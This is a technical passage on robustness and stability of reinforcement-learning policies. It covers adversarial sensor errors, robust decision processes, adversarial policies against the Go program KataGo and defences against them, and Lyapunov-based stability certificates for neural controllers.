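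The cart's position sensor may be 5 cm off, its motor may be weaker than the equations assume, the driver of a second cart may want a collision, or the cart may start from 10 m when every training run began near 4 m. Xu and colleagues also list errors in actions, such as a motor that delivers less than the policy specifies. For a fixed policy, an action error has the same effect as a change in the dynamics.

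### Errors in what the policy observes

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) extended the Markov decision process to cover wrong readings. Its state-adversarial decision process adds a set $B(s)$ for each state $s$, containing every reading that the policy might receive there. For the cart, $B(s)$ holds all positions within 5 cm of the true one. An imaginary adversary picks the reading $\hat s$ from $B(s)$ that hurts the policy most. This adversary represents the worst possible error, so the model applies even when nobody is attacking the sensor.

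For a fixed policy $\pi$, the worst-case return $\tilde V$ from each state satisfies

$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s')\big]$$

The policy chooses its action $a$ from the false reading $\hat s$, but the cart moves from its true state $s$. Zhang and colleagues proved that repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any initial guess for $\tilde V$ converges to the true worst case.

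The worst case can be much worse than a steady error. Consider two policies for the cart, where $\hat p$ is the position reading and the velocity reading is exact:

$$\text{springy: } a = -4(\hat p - 2) - 0.8v \qquad\qquad \text{gentle: } a = -(\hat p - 2) - 2v$$

With an accurate sensor, both policies bring the cart to rest at 2 m. With a sensor that always reads 5 cm too high, both bring it to rest at 1.95 m, which is still inside the 10 cm band. If the error instead changes sign each time the cart swings back, then under the springy policy the errors act like well-timed pushes on a swing, and a cart that started at rest on the target ends up moving about 21 cm to either side of it. Under the gentle policy, such a cart never gets more than 5 cm from the target, whatever the errors. Only the gentle policy therefore meets the robustness requirement near the target.

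Finding the best policy is harder than evaluating a given one. In an ordinary Markov decision process, some deterministic policy is at least as good as every other from every starting state. Zhang and colleagues proved that this guarantee fails when the agent's readings of its state can be wrong. In their three-state counterexample, the policy that is best with accurate readings gets no reward when the adversary swaps the readings, while a policy that acts at random still gets some. There may be no policy that is best from every starting state, because the same reading can come from several true states, and an action that helps in one may hurt in another. A designer then has to decide which starting states matter most.

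Zhang and colleagues also bounded how much return a policy can lose:

$$\max_s \big[V(s) - \tilde V(s)\big] \;\le\; 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max} \cdot D$$

Here $V$ is the return with accurate readings and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one step. $D$ measures how much a wrong reading can change the policy's action probabilities, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The bound is very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and at most one point per step, the factor in front of $D$ is about 19,800, but no policy can earn more than 100 points. The bound is therefore informative only if $D$ is below about 0.005. For a deterministic policy like the cart's, $D$ is 1 if any wrong reading changes the action even slightly.

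This is nearly useless as a guarantee, but Zhang and colleagues used it mainly to justify a change to training. They added a penalty for policies whose actions change a lot within $B(s)$. In ten environments, from Atari games to simulated robots, the penalty made policies considerably more robust to strong attacks. In several environments, it also improved performance without an attack.

### Errors in the assumed dynamics

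In a robust decision process the policy sees the true state, but nobody knows exactly what its actions will do. The designer specifies a set $\mathcal F$ of transition functions and looks for the policy with the best worst case:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{P \in \mathcal F} \; \mathbb E_{\pi, P}\big[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\big]$$

The set can also include uncertain rewards. Xu and colleagues note that this problem is NP-hard for a general $\mathcal F$, so researchers usually assume that the set is rectangular. This means that the worst case for each state and action can be chosen independently of all the others. The problem then splits into small pieces, one for each state and action, and a variant of ordinary dynamic programming solves it:

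$$V(s) = \max_a \min_{P \in \mathcal F_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} P(s')\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

Rectangularity makes the problem tractable by allowing combinations that may never occur. Suppose the cart's motor delivers between 80% and 100% of the acceleration that the policy requests. Starting from 4 m, the fast policy switches from full acceleration to full braking at 3 m. If the motor is at 80% throughout, the cart is moving more slowly at 3 m and brakes more weakly, so it still stops exactly at 2 m. A rectangular set also allows a motor that is at full strength while speeding up and at 80% while braking. The cart then reaches 3 m at 2 m/s, needs 1.25 m to stop, and overshoots the target by 25 cm.

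Whether an engineer should worry about the 25 cm depends on why the motor is weak. If the cart is just heavier than expected, the same factor applies throughout and the overshoot can't happen, so braking early to avoid it wastes time. If the wheels slip only under braking, the overshoot can happen. Xu and colleagues describe sets of models that link the uncertainty in different states, as well as distributionally robust versions, which take the worst case over probability distributions on models instead of over the models. Both usually produce less conservative policies, but they require the designer to know more about the system.

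### What a guarantee is worth depends on the set

A robustness guarantee covers only the set of cases it was proved for. If engineers prove that the cart tolerates errors of up to 5 cm, and a reflection off the wall sometimes shifts the reading by 30 cm, the proof is still correct but does not apply to those readings.

Making the set too large can also be a problem, because there may then be no policy that is guaranteed to meet the requirement. Suppose the sensor could be off by up to 15 cm in either direction. A cart at 1.85 m and a cart at 2.15 m could then produce the same readings forever, and any policy that relies on these readings would treat them identically. The two positions are 30 cm apart and the band is 20 cm wide, so no such policy is guaranteed to keep the cart in the band. The engineers would have to buy a better sensor or relax the requirement.

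Robustness depends on how the errors in the set can change over time, as well as on their size. If the cart's sensor has an unknown but constant offset of up to 5 cm, the springy policy is robust, because the cart settles at most 5 cm from the target. If the error can change freely from step to step within the same 5 cm limit, the policy fails. A claim of robustness to 5 cm of sensor error is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies how the error may change over time.

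Most research on observation errors takes its sets of possible altered observations from image classification, where they contain all images in which the total change is small, or the change is small at every pixel. These sets are mathematically convenient and test a network's sensitivity well, but they poorly describe errors such as mud on a camera lens, which changes a few pixels completely.

### Attacks and proofs bound the worst case from opposite sides

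Suppose a policy's true worst-case return over the chosen set is $W$. Any attack within that set produces a return of at least $W$, while a sound verifier computes a number that is at most $W$.

The two numbers can differ greatly. If the cart's sensor error is drawn at random from −5 to 5 cm at every step, the springy policy typically keeps the cart within 2 cm of the target. A thousand test runs with this noise would almost certainly not include the sequence of errors that moves it 21 cm.

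The simplest way to train a policy against attacks is to attack it during training and let it learn from the results. Zhang and colleagues found that this often made training unstable or barely helped. They cite an earlier attempt on the video game Pong, in which adversarial training raised the score under attack only from −21 to −5, on a scale from −21 to +21. A better approach is to train the attacker as well. For a fixed policy, choosing the false readings that harm it most is itself a reinforcement learning problem, in which the attacker is rewarded for the policy's losses. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) uses this to train the policy and attacker in turns. The learned attacker is usually stronger than a hand-written one, but there is no guarantee that it has found the worst attack.

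Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested the same policies with attacks and with formal verification. Policies trained against a particular attack did better than ordinary ones under that attack. However, the lower bounds on return that the researchers could prove for every allowed perturbation were no better for these policies than for the ordinary ones. Adversarial training may still have improved robustness, because a proven bound can be low either when the policy is fragile or when the verifier's over-approximation is loose.

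### Set-based reinforcement learning

Wendl and colleagues' method trains the policy on the whole set of possible readings at once. It builds on DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions that trains two networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the return that follows an action.

1. The algorithm takes the current state and forms the set of all readings within a distance $\varepsilon$ of it. It represents this set as a zonotope, a centre point plus a list of directions (called generators) along which a point may move by a limited amount.
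2. It passes the set through the actor by bound propagation, which gives another zonotope that contains every action the actor could choose for any of these readings.
3. It carries out the action at the centre of this zonotope, with some random exploration, and stores the result, including the action set, in memory.
4. It trains the critic on a sample of stored steps. In the full version of the method, the critic also receives whole sets and returns a set of estimates $\mathcal Q$ with centre $c$. If $y$ is the usual training target, the loss is

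$$\tfrac12 (c - y)^2 + \frac{\eta}{\varepsilon} \ln\big(\text{diameter of } \mathcal Q\big)$$

5. It updates the actor. The centre of the action set moves in the direction that the critic expects to raise the return, as in ordinary DDPG. At the same time, a penalty on the size of the sets pulls the other points towards the centre.

The first term of the loss falls as accuracy improves and the second falls as the sets shrink, with the weight $\eta$ setting the balance. Because the penalty on set size is logarithmic, halving the diameter lowers it by the same amount however small the set already is. Without the accuracy term, the actor could minimise the penalty by giving the same output for every reading.

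If the cart's reading can be off by 5 cm in either direction, the springy policy's possible accelerations span 0.4 m/s², while the gentle policy's span only 0.1 m/s². The penalty on large action sets therefore pushes the actor towards the gentle policy. It also makes verification easier, because smaller sets at each step leave less excess to accumulate over a run.

Wendl and colleagues tested the method on a navigation task, an inverted pendulum and two simulated quadrotors, one moving only vertically and one in two dimensions. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons. To score a policy, the researchers enclosed all the states it could reach under perturbation and computed the lowest possible return over them. They could verify the set-trained policies for perturbations up to nine times larger than they could for policies trained by other methods. On the vertical quadrotor,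 the policy was robust to perturbations larger than those used in training.

The gain clearly extends beyond the researchers' own verifier, CORA, which uses zonotopes as the training method does. The researchers also gave policies for the navigation task to three other tools. All four tools verified the set-trained policy, in times from 2 seconds to about 32 minutes. Only two could verify the ordinary policy, and CORA took 423 seconds to verify it, compared with 2 seconds for the set-trained one.

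A simpler version of set-based training, which propagates sets only through the actor, gives the most robust policies under large perturbations. But the quadrotor it trains climbs more slowly, and with small perturbations or none, its policies can do worse than an ordinary one. In the published timings, this version takes less than twice as long to train as ordinary DDPG, while the full version takes about four to five times as long. Set-based training doesn't prove anything about the finished policy, so engineers still have to verify the policy afterwards, which requires a model of the dynamics. Existing verifiers could not handle the physics of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, so the only evidence of robustness there is that the policy withstood the attacks the researchers tried.

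### Adversarial policies against KataGo

Engineers can at least write down the set of possible sensor errors. When the disturbance comes from another agent, the set contains every strategy available to that agent, which is usually far too many to enumerate. The game of Go has about $10^{172}$ possible states. Still, robustness seems easy to achieve in Go, because an opponent can only place stones or pass, the best programs are far stronger than any human, and they train against an opponent that is trying to beat them.

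In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. KataGo learned by playing against itself (self-play). It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The amount of search is counted in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move.

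The researchers trained their adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary started from random weights. It faced gradually stronger versions of KataGo because a beginner that loses every game learns very little.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing at such moments, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

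A second adversary, trained against the patched program with about 14% of KataGo's training compute, found a much more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often doesn't fall until one move before the capture.

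| KataGo's search before each move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| none (patched version) | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 visits (patched version) | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. At 10 million visits, it needs more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. More search clearly helps, but not enough to be a practical defence.

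Human amateurs easily beat the adversary, which defeats KataGo only by reaching positions that KataGo's network misjudges. Two other superhuman programs share this weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A Go expert on the research team learned the adversary's strategy from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot a head start of nine stones, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. For comparison, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, won a match against KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with a head start of two stones, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026).

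### Attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from ring positions. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network, even with very little search. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against the improved KataGo, and the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring.

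In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences for Go programs. Robustness in Go cannot be defined as tolerance of small changes to an input, so they called a program robust if it made no losing blunders that a human would avoid, took a lot of training compute to beat, and could overcome weaknesses by searching more.

The first was KataGo's own continued training on ring positions. A new adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the adversary's win rate fell to 27% at 65,536 visits. KataGo's developer added positions from this attack to the training data, but another adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated attack, which won 91% of games at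 512 visits. In it, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions.

For the second defence, they ran an arms race with nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest adversary, and then a new adversary trained against KataGo. The final KataGo reliably beat the earlier adversaries, but the last adversary still won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits. A fresh adversary, which had not trained in the intermediate rounds and used less than 5% of the defender's training compute, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits. The defence therefore made attacks harder, especially when KataGo searched more.

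The third defence replaced the network's architecture. KataGo used a convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods. Its developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging groups that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It lost 78% of games to an adapted adversary at 65,536 visits. Convolution therefore cannot be the only cause of the weakness, and self-play is a plausible cause. A program that plays only a copy of itself may never encounter the positions it misjudges, because the copy misjudges them too.

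*ResTNet* (2024) had better results from combining convolutional and transformer layers, which significantly reduced a ring adversary's success rate from 70.44%. Tseng and colleagues describe this hybrid as more robust but still vulnerable. In August 2026, KataGo's official training run began to switch to transformers, which are stronger and more efficient than its earlier networks. The published ratings come only from games between KataGo networks, so they don't measure whether the new ones resist ring attacks.

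A robust Go program may still be possible. Every defence worked well against the attacks it had trained on, and Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough variety of attacks might be sufficient. The obstacle is compute, since finding new attacks in the arms race took 18 times as much of it as defending against them. Search methods that use less compute may help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one, called MADRID, which looks for situations where a policy plays badly and does not require training an adversary.

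### High average skill and unfamiliar situations

The KataGo results are strong evidence against inferring robustness from skill. A rating measures how well a program plays in the positions that it and its usual opponents tend to reach, but a hostile opponent can steer the game into positions that almost never come up otherwise. KataGo's rating accurately measured its ordinary play, and its 99% win predictions were accurate in most games. Go may be unusual, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, and other training methods have held up well against professionals in poker. But KataGo had several advantages that a warehouse robot or a trading program would lack, including a small set of legal moves and a perfect simulator to train in.

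The attacks also show how hostile behaviour and shift overlap. Ring positions are legal, but self-play rarely produced them, so they were unlike anything in KataGo's training. Shift can also occur without an opponent. If a cart always starts from rest at 4 m in training and takes the fastest route to the target, it never exceeds 2 m/s. From 10 m, the fastest route involves speeds of up to 4 m/s, but the network has had no training above 2 m/s.

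Researchers usually test generalisation by running a policy in a sample of new environments and averaging the results, which can miss rare failures just as ordinary testing does. A proof doesn't depend on the training data, so if a verifier covers every start up to 10 m, the result holds whether or not the policy practised there. But somebody first has to think of including those starts. If a second cart turns up on a track that the engineers modelled as empty, the proof doesn't apply, and they have to rely on noticing the change while the system is running.

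## Stability around a target

Stability concerns what a closed loop does after a small disturbance. Engineers choose a target equilibrium, a state the system would stay in if nothing disturbed it, and ask where the system goes when it starts nearby. For the cart, the equilibrium is rest at 2 m.

### Staying close and settling

An equilibrium is stable if, for every distance $\varepsilon$, there is a distance $\delta$ such that a system starting within $\delta$ of the equilibrium stays within $\varepsilon$ of it forever. It is asymptotically stable if the system also converges to the equilibrium from every starting point close enough to it. The policy that rocks the cart 9 cm to either side of the target fails even the weaker condition, because the cart moves more than 5 cm from the target no matter how close it starts.

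Suppose instead that the policy is $a = -(p-2)$, which acts like a spring with no brake. If the motor could adjust continuously, a cart released 5 cm from the target would swing 5 cm to either side forever, so the equilibrium would be stable but not asymptotically stable. This stability is fragile, because the cart's computer holds each acceleration for a tenth of a second, and that delay makes the swings grow by about 0.25% per step. They double roughly every 28 seconds, so the equilibrium is actually unstable.

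Convergence alone isn't enough either. A policy that answered every push by driving the cart out to 4 m and back would converge without being stable. Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues (2016), in *Stabilization with discounted optimal control*, put both conditions into one inequality for the state $x(k)$ after $k$ steps:

$$\|x(k) - x^*\| \le \eta\big(\|x(0) - x^*\|,\, k\big)$$

Here $x^*$ is the equilibrium. The bound $\eta$ is small when the system starts close to $x^*$, and it falls to zero as $k$ grows.

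The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the system converges to the equilibrium. In a linear system, asymptotic stability implies convergence from every starting state. Neural policies and motor limits make a system nonlinear, and the region may then be small. The usual quick test for stability approximates the system as linear near the equilibrium. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025) point out in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* that this test can establish asymptotic stability but not the extent of the region of attraction.

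Machine-learning researchers also call training "stable" when the reward rises steadily, without sudden collapses. Zhang and colleagues used the word in this sense when they found that adversarial training was often unstable. This sense is unrelated to stability around a target, since smooth and erratic training runs can both produce policies that settle the cart or policies that destabilise it.

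### Lyapunov functions

In 1892 Aleksandr Lyapunov published a way to prove stability without solving the equations of motion. A marble rolling in a bowl loses energy to friction, so it ends up at the bottom whatever path it takes. A Lyapunov function $V$ generalises the marble's energy. It must be zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else, and it must fall along every trajectory until the system reaches the equilibrium.

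If these conditions hold on a bounded set of states with $V \le c$, a system that starts in this set cannot leave it, because $V$ would have to increase. Since $V$ keeps falling, the system converges to the equilibrium, so the whole set belongs to the region of attraction. Checking this requires only the instantaneous motion from each state.

The gentle policy for the cart makes a good example. Let $e = p - 2$ be the cart's position relative to the target, so that the policy is $a = -e - 2v$. The obvious candidate is a spring-like energy, $\tfrac12 e^2 + \tfrac12 v^2$, but its rate of change is $-2v^2$, which is zero whenever the cart is momentarily at rest, even far from the target. A slightly different function avoids the problem:

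$$V = 1.5e^2 + ev + 0.5v^2 = e^2 + \tfrac12(e+v)^2$$

The second form shows that $V$ is positive except at $e = v = 0$. Since $e$ changes at the rate $v$ and $v$ changes at the rate $a$,

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = (3e + v)\,v + (e + v)(-e - 2v) = -(e^2 + v^2)$$

This is negative everywhere except at the target, so the target is asymptotically stable. The calculation assumes that the motor adjusts continuously, but the target is still stable when the motor adjusts every tenth of a second. Over one step, $V$ changes by about $-0.109e^2 - 0.024ev - 0.096v^2$, which is negative everywhere except at the target.

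But the motor can only deliver 2 m/s², so the formula for $a$ holds only where $|e + 2v| \le 2$. On the set $V \le c$, the largest value of $|e + 2v|$ is $3\sqrt c$. The motor therefore stays within its limit if $c \le 4/9$, and the set $V \le 4/9$ is a certified region of attraction. It includes every start from rest between about 1.46 and 2.54 m, and a cart at the target moving at up to 0.94 m/s. The region extends at most 67 cm from the target, so it's also clear of the wall.

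The certified region is much smaller than the true one. A cart at rest at 4 m has $V = 6$, far above 4/9. Yet under the gentle policy its distance from the target after $t$ seconds is $2(1+t)\exp(-t)$ metres, so it glides in without overshooting, enters the 10 cm band after about 4.7 seconds, and never asks for more than 2 m/s². With the wall ignored, a better-chosen function proves convergence from every state. Let $y = e + 2v$, let $\sigma$ be $y$ clipped to the range from −2 to 2, and let $S(y)$ be the area under the clipped function from 0 to $y$. Then

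$$W = \tfrac12 v^2 + S(y), \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = -2\sigma^2$$

$W$ stops falling only where $y = 0$, and the cart passes straight through such states unless it is already at rest on the target. Since $V$ and $W$ describe the same cart and policy, a small certified region may result from a poor choice of function, and failure to find a certificate does not show that a policy is unstable.

### Optimal policies that do not stabilise

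Buşoniu and colleagues warned that discounting can make even an optimal policy unstable. The simplest example, which *discounted infinite horizon lqr* (2017) credits to Postoyan and colleagues, has a state $x$ that is a single number:

$$x^+ = 2x + u$$

Here $x^+$ is the next state and $u$ is the action. When $u = 0$, $x$ doubles at every step. The reward at each step is $-(x^2 + u^2)$, and the policy maximises the discounted sum of rewards.

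The lowest possible cost from $x$ has the form $Px^2$. Standard formulas for linear systems with quadratic costs give an equation for $P$ and the number $m$ by which the optimal policy multiplies $x$ at every step:

$$P = 1 + \frac{4\gamma P}{1 + \gamma P}, \qquad m = \frac{2}{1 + \gamma P}$$

The state shrinks only if the multiplier $m$ is below 1, which requires $\gamma P > 1$. When $\gamma P = 1$, the equation gives $P = 3$ and hence $\gamma = 1/3$, so the optimal policy stabilises the system only if the discount factor exceeds 1/3. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $m$ is about 0.42 and $x$ quickly goes to zero. With $\gamma = 0.25$, $m$ is about 1.22, so $x$ grows by 22% per step and is more than 50 times its starting value after 20 steps.

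The optimisation has worked correctly. With $\gamma = 0.25$, the unstable policy has a discounted cost of about $2.56x^2$, compared with about $3.47x^2$ for $u = -1.5x$, which halves $x$ at every step. The unstable policy uses less control effort now, and discounting gives little weight to the growing errors later. Each step's cost is about 1.5 times the previous one, but its weight is only a quarter as large, so the total stays finite.

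De Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025) explain in *Discounted LQR* that, for such linear systems, the cost function the optimal policy minimises is a Lyapunov function for a different system, in which every step's result is multiplied by $\sqrt\gamma$. The policy therefore guarantees that this scaled system is stable, but the real state may still grow by any factor below $1/\sqrt\gamma$ per step. At each step, the state could nearly double when $\gamma = 0.25$ and grow by about 0.5% when $\gamma = 0.99$.

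The usual remedy is a discount factor closer to 1. Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues (2017) proved in *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* that this works for a broad class of nonlinear systems, provided that the system is controllable and that its being away from the target can be detected from the cost. For any bounded set of starting states and any small neighbourhood of the target, the optimal policy brings the system into that neighbourhood if the discount factor is close enough to 1. Convergence to the target itself needs stronger assumptions.

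The effect is not always gradual, though. De Brusse and colleagues give a two-dimensional system that is stable for discount factors below 0.02, unstable from 0.02 to 0.12, and stable again above that. The system settles if left alone. With a tiny discount factor the policy hardly acts, and with a large one it plans far enough ahead to keep the system stable. In between, it acts for short-term gain and destabilises the system.

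Sufficient conditions for stability are also often much stricter than necessary. In a two-dimensional example by Gaitsgory and colleagues, a simple bound on the optimal cost proves stability only for discount factors above about 0.846, but the cost function is a Lyapunov function down to about 0.334 and the loop remains stable down to about 0.311. When a problem requires a small discount factor, de Brusse and colleagues instead look for a stabilising policy that is nearly optimal. One of their methods improves the policy and enforces stability at each iteration.

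A learner can also fail when the discount factor is adequate. Many algorithms look for a function that satisfies the Bellman equation, which says that the value of a state equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. In the example with $\gamma = 0.9$, the equation for $P$ has two solutions. The positive one gives the stable policy, while the negative one, about −0.27, gives a policy that multiplies $x$ by 2.6 at every step. A sum of positive costs cannot be negative, but an algorithm that only tries to satisfy the equation may still return the negative solution. *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (You, Molu and Abraham, 2025) proves that the equation for a linear system with $n$ state variables has at least $\binom{2n}{n}$ solutions, of which exactly one gives an optimal policy and a stable loop. This lower bound is 924 for six variables and about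 2.7 million for twelve. The paper also shows value-based methods converging to unstable solutions.

Designers who want stability therefore have to check for it separately. According to *Stability analysis of discrete-time finite-horizon discounted optimal control*, the literature on discounted costs, including reinforcement learning, has mostly focused on optimality and "largely ignores stability".

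### Learning a certificate along with the policy

A Lyapunov function for the cart can be written in one line, but nobody can guess one for a neural policy flying a quadrotor, so researchers train one, often as a second neural network.

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) aims to keep a system inside its policy's region of attraction even while the policy is being learned. The method starts with a policy that stabilises a small region and a statistical model of the physics that includes estimates of its own uncertainty. The algorithm repeatedly improves the policy, finds the largest set $V \le c$ on which $V$ decreases despite the uncertainty, and collects new data at the points in this set where the model is least certain. As the model improves, the set can grow. The researchers tested the algorithm on a simulated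 inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor must balance upright, and gave the model too small a mass and no friction. After 50 data points, the certified region was much larger than at the start, and the pendulum never fell.

The guarantee holds only with high probability, because the model may be wrong. In the experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues also used narrower uncertainty margins than the theory requires, which cover each state separately but not all states at once. They used the learned cost function as the Lyapunov function $V$, arguing that it falls along trajectories if every state away from the target has a cost. Their argument leaves out the discount factor, and a discounted cost function can rise along a trajectory. The algorithm would have detected such a rise, because it checks that $V$ falls whatever function is used. It runs this check on a grid, which they acknowledge becomes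 unmanageable as the number of dimensions grows.

Later work mostly assumes known physics and replaces the grid with a verifier. Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, used a mixed-integer program that either proved the Lyapunov condition or returned states that violated it, which then served as training data for the policy and the Lyapunov function. This requires an expensive solver in every round. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, search for violations with a cheap attack instead and run a verifier once at the end:

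1. Choose a box of states around the target, and a form for $V$ that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere whatever its weights are.
2. Estimate the lowest value of $V$ on the surface of the box, and use it to set a threshold $\rho$. The candidate region consists of the states in the box with $V < \rho$.
3. Search the candidate region, by following gradients from many random points, for states where $V$ fails to fall by a set fraction in one step or where the next state lies outside the box.
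4. Add these counterexamples to the training data. Adjust the policy and $V$ together to remove the violations, and to draw chosen states into the region.
5. Repeat until the search finds nothing. Then run α,β-CROWN, the bound-propagation verifier, on the whole box, and find the largest $\rho$ for which the proof succeeds.

Earlier methods required $V$ to fall throughout the box, including places from which the system might never return. They then certified only the largest level set of $V$ that fitted inside the box. In one example by Yang and colleagues, the whole square box is a valid region of attraction, but the older approach certifies only the circle inside it, which covers 79% of the area. For a planar quadrotor, which moves in a vertical plane, training failed completely under the older requirement because the search always found a counterexample somewhere in the box.

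Yang and colleagues also certified policies without access to the full state. Such a policy needs an observer, which estimates the state from the sensor readings. Here the observer is another network. The estimation errors become extra state variables, since the proof must show that they vanish too. One policy balances a pendulum from its angle alone, and another flies the planar quadrotor at constant height using six lidar rays. These proofs allow for a wrong initial estimate but assume the sensors are exact, so they do not establish robustness to sensor noise.

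This training procedure includes no reward for task performance, so the resulting policy has a certified region but may be slow or wasteful within it. Most of these methods need a good initial policy, which reinforcement learning can supply. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) report in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* that joint training from random weights often fails, so they first train the network to copy a conventional linear controller.

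### Larger regions and weaker proofs

In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025), Li, Zhong and colleagues removed much of the dependence on a good initial policy. They train $V$ to approach 1 at the edge of the true region of attraction, using an equation based on Vladimir Zubov's work from the 1960s, and draw training points from both sides of the current estimated edge. They also enlarge the training box whenever converging trajectories leave it. A second stage removes the remaining counterexamples.

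On the pole-balancing task cart-pole, which has four state variables, the certified region has about 330 times the volume of the best earlier one, which came from *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024), a successor to Yang and colleagues' method. On a planar quadrotor, the factor is about 150,000, but the evidence is weaker. A strong search found no state in the region that violated the Lyapunov condition, but the verifier could not prove that none exists. In 58 hours, it did prove that $V$ falls across a very thin band around a smaller set. A quadrotor that starts in that set therefore never leaves it, but it might circle inside forever without reaching the target.

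| Work | System | State variables | What the researchers established | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | pendulum | 2 | proof of convergence | 33 seconds |
| | planar quadrotor | 6 | proof of convergence | 1.1 hours |
| | planar quadrotor with lidar | 8, including estimation errors | proof of convergence | 8.9 hours |
| Li and colleagues | pendulum and other small systems | 2 | proof of convergence to a small set | 3 to 4 seconds |
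| | cart-pole | 4 | proof of convergence to a small set | 21 hours |
| | planar quadrotor | 6 | proof that it stays in a set | 58 hours |
| | full quadrotor | 12 | a million sampled runs converged | no proof |

The times are not directly comparable because Li and colleagues treat time as continuous. Their verifier must bound the slope of $V$ multiplied by the system's velocity, and products of uncertain quantities give loose bounds. Even so, on the small systems it was 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal, the solver that most earlier work on continuous time used.

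Region sizes also depend heavily on the motor. Ledesma Martin and Pauli certified a pendulum whose motor can deliver about eight times the torque needed to hold the rod horizontal. Yang and colleagues' pendulum had a third of that torque, which makes balancing much harder. Ledesma Martin and Pauli also compared several forms of $V$ on the same systems. On the pendulum, a network confined between two quadratic functions certified an average area of 821, compared with 324 for a plain quadratic. On a vehicle following a circular path, the plain quadratic certified the larger area, 56 compared with 24 for the network. A neural certificate is therefore not always worth the extra effort, at least in two dimensions.

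Published certificates have sometimes been wrong. Yang and colleagues found that the code behind an earlier result for a six-variable aircraft had skipped parts of the state space, and the corrected version could not complete the proof. Li and colleagues found two earlier methods in which the policy did not hold the system still at the target, so the target was not an equilibrium and the system could not converge to it as claimed.

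### The last few millimetres

Verification is particularly difficult close to the target, where both $V$ and its rate of change approach zero. For a cart at rest 1 mm from the target, $dV/dt$ is −0.000001, and a slightly loose bound is enough to make it look positive. Ledesma Martin and Pauli therefore exclude a small neighbourhood of the target. Their proof can show that the system ends up close to the target, but not that the target is asymptotically stable. Li and colleagues instead exclude a small level set of $V$, so they can also prove that the system stays inside the excluded region after entering it.

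Algebra can close the gap because a smooth system is almost linear near its equilibrium. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos add a quadratic term to their neural $V$, chosen so that $V$ provably falls near the target, and the solver checks the rest. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, divide the work similarly for systems whose equations they must first identify from data. They assume that the true equations combine functions from a known list. When the data contain bounded errors, they require $V$ to fall for every model consistent with the data.

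### Random disturbances

If chance affects the motion, $V$ may rise on some steps even under a good policy. The natural requirement is that it falls on average. Su, De Sterck and Liu (2025), in *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems*, show what follows if this holds throughout the set $V < c$, except at the target. From a start $x_0$ in the set, the system stays in the set and converges to the target with probability at least

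$$1 - \frac{V(x_0)}{c}$$

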